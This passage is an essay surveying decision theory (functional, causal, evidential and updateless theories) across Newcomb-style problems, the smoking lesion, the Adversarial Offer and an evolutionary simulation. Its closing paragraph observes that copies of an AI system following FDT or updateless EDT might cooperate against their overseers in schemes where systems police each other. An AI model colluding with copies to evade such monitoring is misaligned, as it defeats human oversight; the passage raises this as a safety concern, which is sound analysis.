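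Levinstein and Soares conclude that an agent following CDT will shoot 25% of the time, however strong the correlation between shooting and the lesion. That is true only if the correlation is almost perfect. With the frequencies in the story, the lesion is 2/3 likely given that someone shoots (0.16 / 0.24) and 1/19 likely given that they don't (0.04 / 0.76). If *s* is the probability that you shoot, then

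(2/3) × *s* + (1/19) × (1 − *s*) = 0.25

so *s* is 9/28, or about 32%. In the version with an almost perfect correlation, the agent does shoot 25% of the time and gets −7.5 on average, when it could have had 0 by never shooting. Levinstein and Soares think this is irrational.

FDT can't replace the act with the function's output in the same graph, because an arrow from the lesion to that output would mean that a lesion can change what a mathematical function returns on a given input. So the lesion must affect the act by some other route, which the story doesn't describe.

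Levinstein and Soares supply one possible route. Everyone has one of two built-in programs. The first shoots automatically with probability *y*, the second holds fire automatically with probability *y*, and otherwise both do whatever FDT recommends. People with the lesion are more likely to have the first program. When the automatic part takes over, FDT's recommendation makes no difference. The rest of the time, shooting is worth 2, as calculated above, so recommending it adds

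(1 − *y*) × 2 = 2 − 2*y*

to the expected payoff. FDT therefore recommends shooting. Levinstein and Soares defend this advice on the grounds that, when FDT does control the act, the link between the lesion and shooting has been cut.

But this version doesn't fit the story's frequencies if everyone in the population shoots when free to choose, as FDT advises. The shooting rates for people with and without the lesion would then add up to 2 − *y*, which is at least 100%, whereas the story's rates of 80% and 10% add up to only 90%. The frequencies do fit if *y* is 0.9 and everyone else holds fire when free to choose. So, as in the smoking lesion case, the correlation has to come from people who decide differently from the agent.

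Levinstein and Soares accept that the right answer would differ if the story's details were filled in differently, and they know of no version that causes trouble for FDT. This protects the theory from a counterexample but doesn't help the person holding the gun. She would need to know how the lesion and her reasoning together determine whether she fires, and she can't learn this from the frequencies.

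### Predictors who don't model you

In these two cases, the doubt is about how the agent's own mind works. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* raises a similar doubt about predictors. The predictor might just ask where you are from, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She might know how you have chosen before. Or she might have painted the transparent box green because she knows green is your favourite colour and you will struggle to leave it behind. Like Neal's predictor, which sorts people into categories, she doesn't model your reasoning, but if she does even slightly better than chance, you face a version of Newcomb's problem.

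MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory. He also doubts that the appeal of one-boxing depends much on how the predictor makes her forecast.

Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT sometimes recommends two-boxing. In their example, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, you have blue eyes, and you know that the predictor looks only at eye colour. You should take both boxes, because your reasoning doesn't affect her forecast. A commenter on MacAskill's post, who edited Levinstein and Soares's paper at MIRI, argues more generally that you should take one box if the predictor relies on something you control by deciding, and that otherwise you may as well take both and get the extra $1,000.

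That is convincing about eye colour, but it is less helpful when the predictor knows your past choices, because your decision function also produced those, from slightly different inputs. Whether you should imagine them changing along with your present choice depends on how similar two decisions have to be for one to change with the other. Levinstein and Soares concede that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms and that nobody has a full one.

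In a comment on MacAskill's post, Abram Demski suggests that even a forecast based on nationality could depend a little on your reasoning. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale is part of why you take two boxes. When you imagine deciding to take one, perhaps you should imagine those readers taking one as well. Say the predictor fills the box for Scots if more than half of them take one box. If 45% of Scots are one-boxers who never read the tale, the readers would bring the total to 55%, and the box would be full. If only 20% are, the readers would bring it to 30%, and the box would stay empty.

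Demski treats handling such cases as a requirement for a future theory of dependence. The cases also show that, to apply FDT to an ordinary predictor, an agent would have to find out who shares its reasoning, which part of it they share, and how the predictor uses their behavior.

### How much can depend on a small change?

MacAskill also objects that no sharp line separates a predictor from a statistical regularity. In his example, a physical process, S, makes some people inclined to take one box and also puts money in the box for them. FDT treats S like the lesion and recommends taking both boxes. In a second version, S no longer supplies the money. Instead, another agent examines S, works out whether it will make you take one box, and fills the box if so. MacAskill expects FDT's supporters to recommend one-boxing in this version, and he finds it arbitrary that the advice should change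 because another agent now fills the box. He then imagines a series of cases in which S gradually becomes more complicated and more like a predictor, and argues that at some point a tiny change in S would reverse FDT's advice.

The commenter from MIRI disputes the first example, arguing that FDT recommends both boxes either way because S comes before your decision, whoever looks at it. In response to the series, the commenter says that good decisions often change suddenly. If the price of one hotel falls by imperceptible steps until it is cheaper than another, at some point you switch. Demski adds that a tiny adjustment can also change CDT's advice, for example a small change in the bias of a coin that determines which of two causal structures holds.

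The comparison with hotels omits how much it matters to switch at the right point. When one hotel's price falls just below the other's, the two are about equally good, so switching a little early or late hardly matters. But in MacAskill's series, if dependence is all or nothing, a tiny change in S takes one-boxing from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $979,000 better (with a 99% accurate predictor).

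A defender of FDT could let dependence come in degrees, or have the agent divide its confidence among several graphs. Levinstein and Soares give a formula for the second option, which has the same form as CDT's:

EU(a) = Σᵢ P(Gᵢ) × Σₛ P(s | doᵢ(FDT(P, G) = a)) × U(a, s)

Suppose an agent gives probability *g* to the graph in which the forecast depends on its function. One-boxing is then better if

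*g* × $979,000 > (1 − *g*) × $1,000

which holds when *g* is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. As *g* passes that value, the two options are equally good, so the agent's choice still switches but no large sum turns on exactly where. The price is that small doubts now matter a great deal. A similarly slight suspicion that cancer depends on her decision function could stop a follower of FDT from smoking in the lesion case. She would need some standard for when such a suspicion is reasonable, and FDT doesn't yet provide one.

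### Which algorithm is a machine running?

MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He describes two calculators that are identical, except that one, from a foreign land, puts a minus sign in front of numbers that would normally have none and omits it from numbers that would normally have one. If the sign means there what it means here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators do the same sum but write it differently. MacAskill thinks that only our interpretation of the symbols settles which is right. If the same is true of a predictor's simulation of you, then whether FDT recommends one box or two depends on an arbitrary choice of notation.

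One reader replied that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed translation turns each one's outputs into the other's, and that this is all FDT needs. Suppose the simulation runs in French and returns "deux boîtes" whenever you return "two boxes". The pair "one box" and "une boîte" is better than the pair "two boxes" and "deux boîtes", whatever you call the algorithms. This answers the calculator example, because you can work out one display from the other under either interpretation.

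But on most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if its physical states can be mapped onto the algorithm's states. Such mappings are easy to find, so a single process may run a great many algorithms at once. MacAskill imagines that part of the US economy matches your decision function under one of these mappings. Under FDT, you would then have to imagine the economy changing with your choice of boxes.

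Demski agrees that a satisfactory account should rule this out, and that FDT's defenders don't have such an account. He thinks other subjects need the same kind of fact. For instance, he believes that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations are occurring in it. He also suggests that an agent's view of what depends on its function could be subjective, like its probabilities, though he admits that less indeterminacy would be better.

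On a subjective standard, what depends on your function is whatever you could learn about from its output before you had finished your calculations. This standard would deal with the economy fairly well. Somebody has to know what the economy does before they can build the mapping, so you would learn nothing new about the economy from your function's output. You would learn a great deal about a competent simulation of you, whether it was in French or in English.

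### Forgetting what you have seen

The forum post *Operationalizing FDT* develops this idea into a procedure. The post describes an operation to perform on a graph and proposes some ways to find the graph.

The operation is a "logical do-operator", FDT's counterpart to Pearl's "do" in CDT. An agent following CDT can't already have observed the effects of its act, because they are in the future. So it makes no difference whether intervening on the act includes forgetting any observations of its effects.

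In FDT's graph, an agent can observe something downstream of her own decision. In Parfit's hitchhiker, suppose that the rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. Whether the hitchhiker reaches town depends on whether her algorithm pays, so "I am in town" is downstream of "my algorithm pays", and she can see that she is in town. If she keeps that observation fixed when she compares her options, paying just loses her 1. If she sets it aside and recalculates whether she would be in town, paying is worth 999 and not paying is worth 0. The do operator therefore has to discard the observation to give FDT's usual advice, which is to pay.

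There is a further choice about whether the operator cuts the arrows that lead into the variable the agent sets:

| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Doesn't pay the driver | Pays the driver |
| Leave incoming arrows | EDT: doesn't pay the driver | Pays the driver |

The two versions that forget disagree about a logical analogue of the termite letter. Suppose you find a proof that you will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money does nothing to keep you alive. If you leave the incoming arrows in place, you burn the money because doing so is still good news about your survival, whereas if you cut them, you keep it. *Operationalizing FDT* leaves open which version is better and whether an agent of this kind could ever know such a fact.

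The post's final version goes further and has the agent never update on any observation, because updating can make it count the same thing twice. The Sleeping Beauty problem is an example. If a fair coin lands heads, you wake once, and if it lands tails, you wake twice, with no memory of the other time. Each time you wake, you can bet on tails. If you treat waking as evidence for tails, because tails produces more wakings, you think tails is twice as likely as heads. If you also credit your decision with the bets you make on both tails wakings, as FDT does, you count the extra waking twice and would risk up to $4 on each waking to win $1. But if you risk $3 on each waking, you win $2 in total on tails and lose $3 on heads, which are equally likely, so you lose 50 cents on average.

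An agent that never updates on waking avoids this, but it must still revise its beliefs in response to logical arguments, or it couldn't calculate anything. So it can update after working out a sum in its head, but not after reading the answer off a calculator, because the display is an observation. *Operationalizing FDT* admits that this boundary is "arbitrary and ugly".

### Finding arrows between logical facts

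*Operationalizing FDT* proposes finding the graph by looking for patterns of independence, as causal discovery methods do, but among logical facts. Suppose two long and unrelated calculations each produce a whole number. Before you do them, each result is 50% likely to be odd, and learning one wouldn't change the odds for the other. Then you learn that their product is even. The second number now has a one in three chance of being odd. If you work out that the first number is odd, that chance falls to zero. The numbers were independent until you took the product into account, and this pattern marks the product as their common effect. So the arrows run from the numbers to the product, as one would expect, since the numbers explain the product.

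This stops working once you know both numbers, because all the probabilities are then 0 or 1 and any two facts count as independent. An agent that has already worked out what its function returns would therefore find no arrows from it. The post offers three ways around this.

The simplest approach is to give the agent a model of the world that includes probabilities for logical facts, and a way to return to what it knew before it learned those facts. It might restore an earlier state of its memory or erase certain arguments. *Operationalizing FDT* gives no definite method for doing this. The difficulty is making the agent forget that its algorithm takes one box without also making it forget that the forecast depends on what the algorithm does.

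Another proposal uses a logical inductor, which revises its probabilities for mathematical statements step by step. The agent rewinds by looking up the probabilities from an earlier step. Someone still has to choose that step. It must be late enough for the probabilities to reflect that the predictor computes the same function as the agent, but early enough that they don't already settle the function's output. For some decisions, there may be no such step.

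The most original proposal doesn't need ignorance at all. It adapts a measure of how much two strings of symbols, X and Y, have in common:

I(X : Y) = K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y)

Here K is the length of the shortest program that prints the string or strings. For logical facts, the measure uses proof length instead. Two facts are related if the shortest proof of both is shorter than their separate proofs combined. Suppose proving what you will choose takes 1,000 lines. If the predictor simulates you, the proof of what she will forecast repeats nearly all of those lines, so a single proof of both might take 1,020 lines instead of 2,000. If she looks only at your eye colour, the two proofs have little in common. The measure also comes in degrees, which might help with MacAskill's series of cases.

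People usually become confident of a mathematical claim long before they can prove it, so *Operationalizing FDT* proposes replacing proofs with heuristic arguments. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes these arguments as essentially a way of formalising what a mechanism is. But a paper Xu co-wrote formulates the problem of making such arguments precise, so the proposal depends on other unfinished work.

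It is also unclear whether the graphs would match anyone's idea of what depends on what. A reader of the post noticed one reason for doubt, which is that the measure can detect facts that support each other but not facts that count against each other. You can always prove two facts together by putting their separate proofs end to end, so a joint proof is never appreciably longer than the two combined. Shared proof lines also have no direction, so the arrows' directions would have to be inferred from patterns among three or more facts.

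Those patterns may not be enough, because different graphs can imply the same independences, as with smoking, disease and the substance in the blood. For logical facts, no trial can distinguish between such graphs. *Operationalizing FDT* relies on the hope that real graphs contain enough variables for some further pattern to reveal the direction of dependence. Its procedure starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, tests the guess against the independences, and revises it until they match. The post acknowledges that a proper formalisation would do without the guess. It also declines to work through the smoking lesion, a serious omission because that is where an agent most needs a way to tell FDT's graphs apart.

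Demski isn't convinced that these arrows are harder to learn than causal ones. He imagines a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself, which always makes the same move as the robot. The robot could easily conclude that it controls the simulation, and would find it harder to discover that the two run on separate computers and have no effect on each other. So ordinary methods for learning causes might produce FDT's graph without anyone intending it.

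Demski concedes that a graph found by accident isn't much of a foundation. The accident would also produce arrows that FDT doesn't want. If a robot treated its own choices as experiments when a hidden fault influenced both those choices and its battery life, it would conclude that the choices drain the battery, much as a smoker might wrongly conclude that smoking causes the cancer in the lesion case. Such a robot would be closer to following EDT. (MacDermott and colleagues suggest an updateless version of EDT as a probable substitute for FDT, partly because it needs only ordinary probabilities.)

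### Where causal methods are enough

Most of FDT's graph is an ordinary causal graph, even when a predictor is involved. In Newcomb's problem, the arrows from the forecast to the box and from the box to the payoff are causal, and an agent could confirm them with a trial. Only the arrow from the agent's function to the forecast requires more than a trial to confirm.

Experiments can help with that arrow too. You could give the predictor thousands of programs and see whether her forecasts depend on what the programs do or on a superficial feature, such as the language they are written in. If she is still right after you rewrite the programs to look completely different, she is probably working out what they return. That would be good causal evidence about how she makes her forecasts. But no experiment can justify FDT's instruction to imagine her calculation coming out differently when you imagine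 yours coming out differently.

Many decisions don't require that step. When the agent's function affects the outcome only through its act, FDT's graph is CDT's graph plus an arrow from the function to the act, and setting the function's output has the same consequences as setting the act. For example, suppose a patient is deciding whether to take a drug, and nobody's forecast of her choice affects her recovery. If she follows FDT, she can use the same hospital records as she would under CDT, with the same adjustment for how ill the patients in them were.

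## Which theory leaves its users better off?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by pointing to its results. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow FDT win $990,000 on average, and people who follow CDT win $11,000. They argue that whatever theory you hold, you would be glad to hear that your daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wants. They add that if CDT were the correct account of rationality, you would have a reason to stop her from learning it.

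Yudkowsky and Soares also make other arguments for FDT, but think those get their force from the argument that FDT leaves its users better off. One of them concerns precommitment. A follower of CDT who is warned that she will soon face Newcomb's predictor would pay up to $979,000 to bind herself to one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave as though you had, which saves you the expense and works without a warning.

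Proponents of FDT also think that a correct theory should endorse its own use, and CDT doesn't. An agent that follows CDT and can rewrite its own program will switch to one-boxing, but only against predictors who haven't studied it yet, because the rewrite can't change forecasts that have already been made. If it rewrites itself at noon on Tuesday, it will then take one box if the predictor examined it after noon and both boxes if she examined it before. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept this sort of inconsistency over time as rational.

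The argument from the value of information works better against EDT than against CDT. Economists usually hold that a rational agent never expects free information to make it worse off. Yet an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, since she will take both boxes if she can see the million and only one if she can't. A CDT agent takes both boxes either way, so she has no use for the blindfold.

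### Does Newcomb's problem reward irrationality?

Causal decision theorists have long replied that one-boxers get rich because the predictor rewards irrationality. She gives two-boxers a worse pair of boxes, and they then do the best they can with it. Any theory can look good in an environment that rewards its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves imagine a predictor who enriches only followers of "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but nobody would adopt the theory for that reason.

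Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor doesn't care how you reach your decision. Someone who takes one box out of superstition gets the million too. They call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. A problem is unfair if a mind reader pays people for following EDT, or for what they would do in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say they haven't found a way to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

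Nobody has defined fairness precisely, though, and Yudkowsky and Soares show in a footnote why it is hard. Suppose players of a game are punished whenever they choose the same option as a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT. Fiona always loses this game. Carl, who follows CDT, can win by working out what the copy will do and choosing something else. The punishment depends only on what players choose, not on how they choose it, but the game is plainly rigged against Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather compare her result with Carl's result against a copy of *Carl*, a game he always loses. They don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether there always is one.

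Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the answer varies with the meaning of "depends". If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control. You get the class of problems that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind only if you define dependence roughly as in FDT.

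So the claim that FDT wins every fair problem is not yet an independent argument for FDT. But one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem however we define fairness, and causal decision theorists agree.

### Two ways of keeping score

Schwarz points out that there are two ways to measure how well people do. You can compare how they fare once they face a given decision, or you can also count which decisions they come to face. When both boxes are transparent and the predictor is 99% accurate, the two measures disagree:

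| What the agent sees | Follower of CDT gets | Follower of FDT gets |
|---|---|---|
| Full box | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Empty box | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average over both | $11,000 | $990,010 |

CDT does at least as well as FDT in each of the first two rows but far worse on average, because its followers rarely see a full box. The figures follow the same pattern as those for the drug that helped both severe and mild patients but looked harmful overall. It was right to compare patients of the same severity because taking the drug didn't make anyone severely ill. That reason doesn't apply to comparing the theories row by row, because being disposed to take both boxes does make the predictor leave one empty.

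Schwarz agrees that counting such effects makes sense, and that an engineer designing an agent should ask which decision rule will bring it the most utility over its lifetime. But he thinks a better test of a theory is how well its followers do across a wide range of decisions, however those decisions came about. He says selfish followers of CDT generally do better by that test. A reader objected that the cases where FDT does worse could never happen. Schwarz replied that they could, because his predictors are reliable but not perfect. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one.

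Comparing the theories only in cases where a blackmail letter has already arrived seems right for someone who is holding one and wants to know what to do. It is less suited to finding out which theory leaves its users better off, because it ignores how rarely people who refuse to pay get such letters.

### Procreation

Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks FDT does worse on any measure. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather live miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have a child. A follower of CDT in his position stays childless and has a much better life.

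Suppose, for illustration, that a good life is worth 100, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0, and that people who decide against children have one anyway 5% of the time. Under FDT, the output "have a child" is worth 10, and "don't" is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5. The son who follows FDT therefore has a child and gets 10, while a son with the same father who follows CDT decides against it and gets 100.

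A defender of FDT could say that this is the game against Fiona's copy again. Both sons owe their lives to a father who followed FDT. If the second son's father had followed CDT, the son would have had a 5% chance of being born, so his prospects would have been worth 5. That is a reasonable reply, but it brings back the undefined notion of fairness. The case also favours Schwarz more than blackmail does, because someone who refuses to pay blackmailers benefits from being that kind of person, while the son gets nothing from his own willingness to have a child, since only his father's mattered.

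### Right acts and useful procedures

MacAskill suspects that arguments about results confuse what makes a choice right with how to go about choosing. You win at chess by checkmating the other king, but you would play badly if you thought only about that, so players follow rules of thumb such as keeping the queen back early on. Moral philosophers make the same distinction, calling the standard for right acts a criterion of rightness and the method for choosing a decision procedure. A utilitarian thinks the right act is whichever produces the most wellbeing, but she may do more good by almost never lying than by calculating each time.

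In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that philosophers propose CDT and EDT as criteria of rightness, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to be asking which procedure would give an agent the most utility over its lifetime. If he is right, FDT could be a useful procedure even though CDT is the correct standard for judging acts.

He doubts that FDT is the best procedure, either. Which procedure is best depends on the world you live in, and if people there burn followers of FDT at the stake, you should hope your daughter follows something else. Besides, nobody could carry out the calculations of any of these theories all day long, so the best procedure for a human being is a collection of shortcuts.

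MacAskill also says that if your daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, you should hope she follows EDT. In a case like the smoking lesion, it would be good *news* that she follows EDT, because her refraining from smoking would be a sign that she is healthy, but it wouldn't make her healthier. FDT's supporters reject that kind of reasoning when the daughter is deciding whether to smoke, so they can't rely on it when her parents are choosing a theory for her. They need to show that following FDT would *make* her better off. In Newcomb's problem it would, provided she adopts it before the predictor studies her.

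MacAskill proposes applying CDT to everything, including rules and characters as well as acts, and calls this view Global CDT. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person you are and choose their partners accordingly. He says similar things about blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker. On his view, someone with the right character will sometimes act irrationally, and that is just a drawback of having that character.

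By changing their character, CDT agents can get most of what Yudkowsky and Soares want wherever character has causal effects. This doesn't help an agent who first thinks about Newcomb's problem after the predictor has left, or one who plays a single game against an alien who happens to run the same algorithm, since becoming more cooperative has no effect on the alien.

### The Adversarial Offer

In Newcomb's problem, followers of CDT can say they made the best of a bad situation. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case where they could have walked away. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice with 75% accuracy and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy.

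Whichever box he buys has money in it only if she was wrong. On average he gets

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

and FDT and EDT both recommend keeping the dollar. Under CDT, the calculation starts from the fact that the money is already in place. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities he gives to her having predicted that he would buy the first box or the second. A box contains $3 unless she predicted that he would buy it, so

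P(money in first box) = 1 − *p*₁

P(money in second box) = 1 − *p*₂

Since *p*₁ and *p*₂ add up to at most 1, the probabilities 1 − *p*₁ and 1 − *p*₂ add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. The corresponding box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to the buyer. CDT therefore recommends buying a box, whatever he believes about the forecast. Deliberating to equilibrium, as Joyce and Arntzenius suggest for Death in Damascus, only makes him value the two boxes equally, at 50 cents or more each. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

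Oesterheld and Conitzer then add a step that turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that otherwise he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he follows CDT and pays. He loses 20 cents for certain, when he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

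A causal decision theorist might reply that someone who declines the boxes isn't so clever, because the seller probably predicted this and filled them both. Causal decision theorists similarly complain that one-boxers pass up $1,000. The complaint is less comforting here, because the person who declines breaks even while the buyer loses money.

The seller needs little skill at predicting the buyer. If she correctly predicts the buyer's choice 60% of the time, she can put $2.25 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. The buyer then values one of the boxes at least 12.5 cents above its price, but loses 10 cents on average. Many people are that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program whose code the seller can read,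 she can predict its choice every time.

If the buyer has a coin that the seller can't predict, he can make money by letting it choose the box. CDT permits this but doesn't require it, because he never strictly prefers the coin to both boxes. The seller can also empty the boxes if she sees a coin. Using it would then *cause* him to lose his dollar, so CDT recommends choosing a box without it, which makes his choice predictable again.

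One could also object to judging a theory by a series of choices, since CDT's followers have a good reason to change their minds once Newcomb's predictor has made her forecast. But nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday, and the original offer involves only one choice.

A more promising reply changes CDT slightly, by letting the buyer use several sets of probabilities for the boxes, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. He would judge each option by whichever set makes it look worst. He would then decline both boxes, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer take this repair seriously, but they call the offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT.

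The seller's offer seems more damaging to CDT than Newcomb's problem, partly because the seller has a motive. Nobody gains by giving millions to one-boxers, whereas anyone who can predict followers of CDT a little better than chance can make money from them. The case doesn't favour FDT over EDT, however, since both recommend declining the offer.

### A population of agents

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) tests the theories against each other in a simulation. A population of 10,000 agents plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets 1. At the start, a third of the agents always cooperate, a third always defect (which is how Topper models CDT) and a third follow FDT. Before choosing, each agent gets a signal of its partner's type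 that is right 90% of the time. The FDT agents work out that they should cooperate if the signal reads "FDT" and defect otherwise.

In the first round, followers of FDT can expect to earn 6.8, followers of CDT 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1. In each generation, 1% of the agents reproduce and 1% die, with the odds favouring agents that have earned more, and another 0.1% switch to a random type. FDT came to dominate, and its followers still won eventually when the signal was right only about 65% of the time. At 60% or less, they lost their advantage because they always defected too.

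FDT also won when CDT began with a large majority, but only with random switching. Without it, followers of CDT continued to outnumber followers of FDT by about nine to one. When followers of FDT are rare, an "FDT" signal is probably a mistake, so they defect like everyone else and earn no more. They start cooperating only when they are roughly as numerous as the followers of CDT, and they need random switching to reach that number.

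The simulation also doesn't show that agents need FDT to succeed. The signal reveals each agent's type, and the agents that succeed are those that cooperate with their own type. A crude program that cooperated with anything resembling itself and otherwise defected would have earned just as much.

Topper ran two other games. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, FDT took over quickly with a 99% accurate predictor. When Topper drew the payoffs and the accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated three runs out of six. These results add little to the averages above, because the agents reproduce according to their winnings.

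In the last game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two thirds of the average. With equal numbers of random guessers, followers of CDT and followers of FDT, the CDT group guesses 23.68 and the FDT group guesses 21.05, which is exactly two thirds of the average. But Topper's followers of CDT leave one another out of their calculations. CDT doesn't require this, since a player can predict what similar players will guess without thinking that their own guess affects the others. Topper acknowledges that this model of CDT is rather shallow.

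### Are there cheaper ways to get the same gains?

FDT requires a graph that nobody knows how to find, so it matters whether a simpler approach would work as well. A follower of CDT can commit herself to a choice in advance, but Yudkowsky and Soares object that this takes foresight and often money, and that she must do it again for each new kind of problem. Rewriting her whole decision procedure would be more efficient, if she could do it, but it wouldn't help with forecasts that people have already made.

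Schwarz would change what the agent wants instead. If he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would have it follow CDT and care what happens to others. Prisoners who care about each other's sentences cooperate. Someone proud enough would rather be ruined than submit to a blackmailer, so blackmailers who know this leave him alone. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks the problem "practically never" comes up.

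For the recipe to work, an agent must care mainly about partners who care back. With Topper's payoffs, an agent that valued every partner's winnings as much as its own would always cooperate, and the unconditional cooperators did worst of all. The agent's pride must also be very strong. In mechanical blackmail, where you can pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, you would have to mind giving in as much as losing $999,000. People do sometimes feel this strongly, though, and pride doesn't require a theory of impossible suppositions.

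A third possibility is to keep CDT's or EDT's way of evaluating options but choose a whole decision rule, without first updating on what you have seen. MacDermott and colleagues set out six theories that result from combining these features:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
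| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Followers of updateless CDT get the money in both box problems, and they could in principle learn what they need to know from experiments that assign decision rules at random. They also turn down the Adversarial Offer if they evaluate each rule as though they already had it when the seller made her prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a version called policy-CDT, whose followers choose the plan they would have committed to at some earlier time. If that time is the Monday after the prediction, they avoid paying the 20 cents but still buy a box when the seller makes her offer only once. A theory of this sort has to specify which earlier time to use, and it is hard to see why one would be better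 than another.

Updateless EDT agrees with FDT in all three columns, including cooperation with the twin. It needs only the probability of each outcome given that the agent has a certain decision rule, not a causal graph or impossible suppositions. MacDermott and colleagues think it differs from FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. They conclude that it is "probably an adequate substitute for FDT" for making decisions and for analysing the incentives of machine learning systems.

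The termite letter supports them. Having the rule "pay if a letter comes" is no sign that the house is clean, so updateless EDT, unlike ordinary EDT, recommends refusing to pay, as FDT does. Updateless EDT treats the cosmic ray the same way. A ray can flip your act without changing your rule, so having the rule "take the $100" is no sign that a ray has struck.

Still, a gene could influence people's rules as well as their acts. If people whose rule is to smoke had the lesion more often, and nothing else you knew explained the connection, updateless EDT would recommend a different rule because having it would be evidence that you don't have the lesion. An agent that becomes certain it doesn't have a particular rule also can't work out what to expect given that it does. And all three updateless theories share FDT's least popular advice, to take the box with the bomb. So updateless EDT is an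 easier way to get FDT's results, but only for someone who already accepts choosing without updating.

### How often does it matter?

Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomblike problems are common in practice, and one of their examples is a vote. Ten people can each spend $1,000 to vote, and each gets $1,000,000 if all ten do. Followers of FDT who know that they reason alike will vote. Yudkowsky and Soares say that followers of CDT won't, unless they are already convinced that the others will. But a follower of CDT will vote if she thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that the other nine all will. If she treats their choices as independent, she will vote as long as she thinks each of them is more than about 46% likely to vote.

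Their other example is someone who would value getting fit at $1,000,000 but gains $1,000 from each gym session he skips. They argue that a follower of CDT always skips, because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient for going next week. But going today would be worth it if it raised his chance of getting fit by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and forming a habit could easily do that.

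*An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* argues more generally that Newcomblike problems should turn up all the time. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, EDT recommends cooperating if your partner is even slightly more likely than chance to choose as you do, and people are alike enough for that to be true of strangers. This argument relies heavily on the payoffs, which put $1,000,000 at stake against $1,000. With those payoffs, your cooperating needs to raise the probability that your partner cooperates by only 0.1 percentage points. With Topper's payoffs, the increase would have to be 50 points, and few strangers are that alike. Besides, FDT takes the resemblance into account only if it comes from shared reasoning, so FDT will disagree with CDT less often than EDT does.

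The two theories will rarely recommend different acts to people in a one-off choice with a stranger, and when they do, affection, pride or reputation will often lead people to cooperate anyway. MacDermott and colleagues expect more disagreement among AI systems. Humans seldom meet exact copies or near-perfect predictors of themselves, but others can copy a program or inspect its source code or weights. Yudkowsky and Soares add that programmers often act on predictions of what their systems will do, which also puts the systems in Newcomblike problems.

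A decision theory that benefits an AI system may not benefit the people who rely on it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that some proposals for keeping AI safe have several systems police one another, in the hope that each will do best by exposing the others. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the designers want the players to defect. Copies of a system that follows CDT would defect, but copies of one that follows FDT or updateless EDT might cooperate against their overseers.
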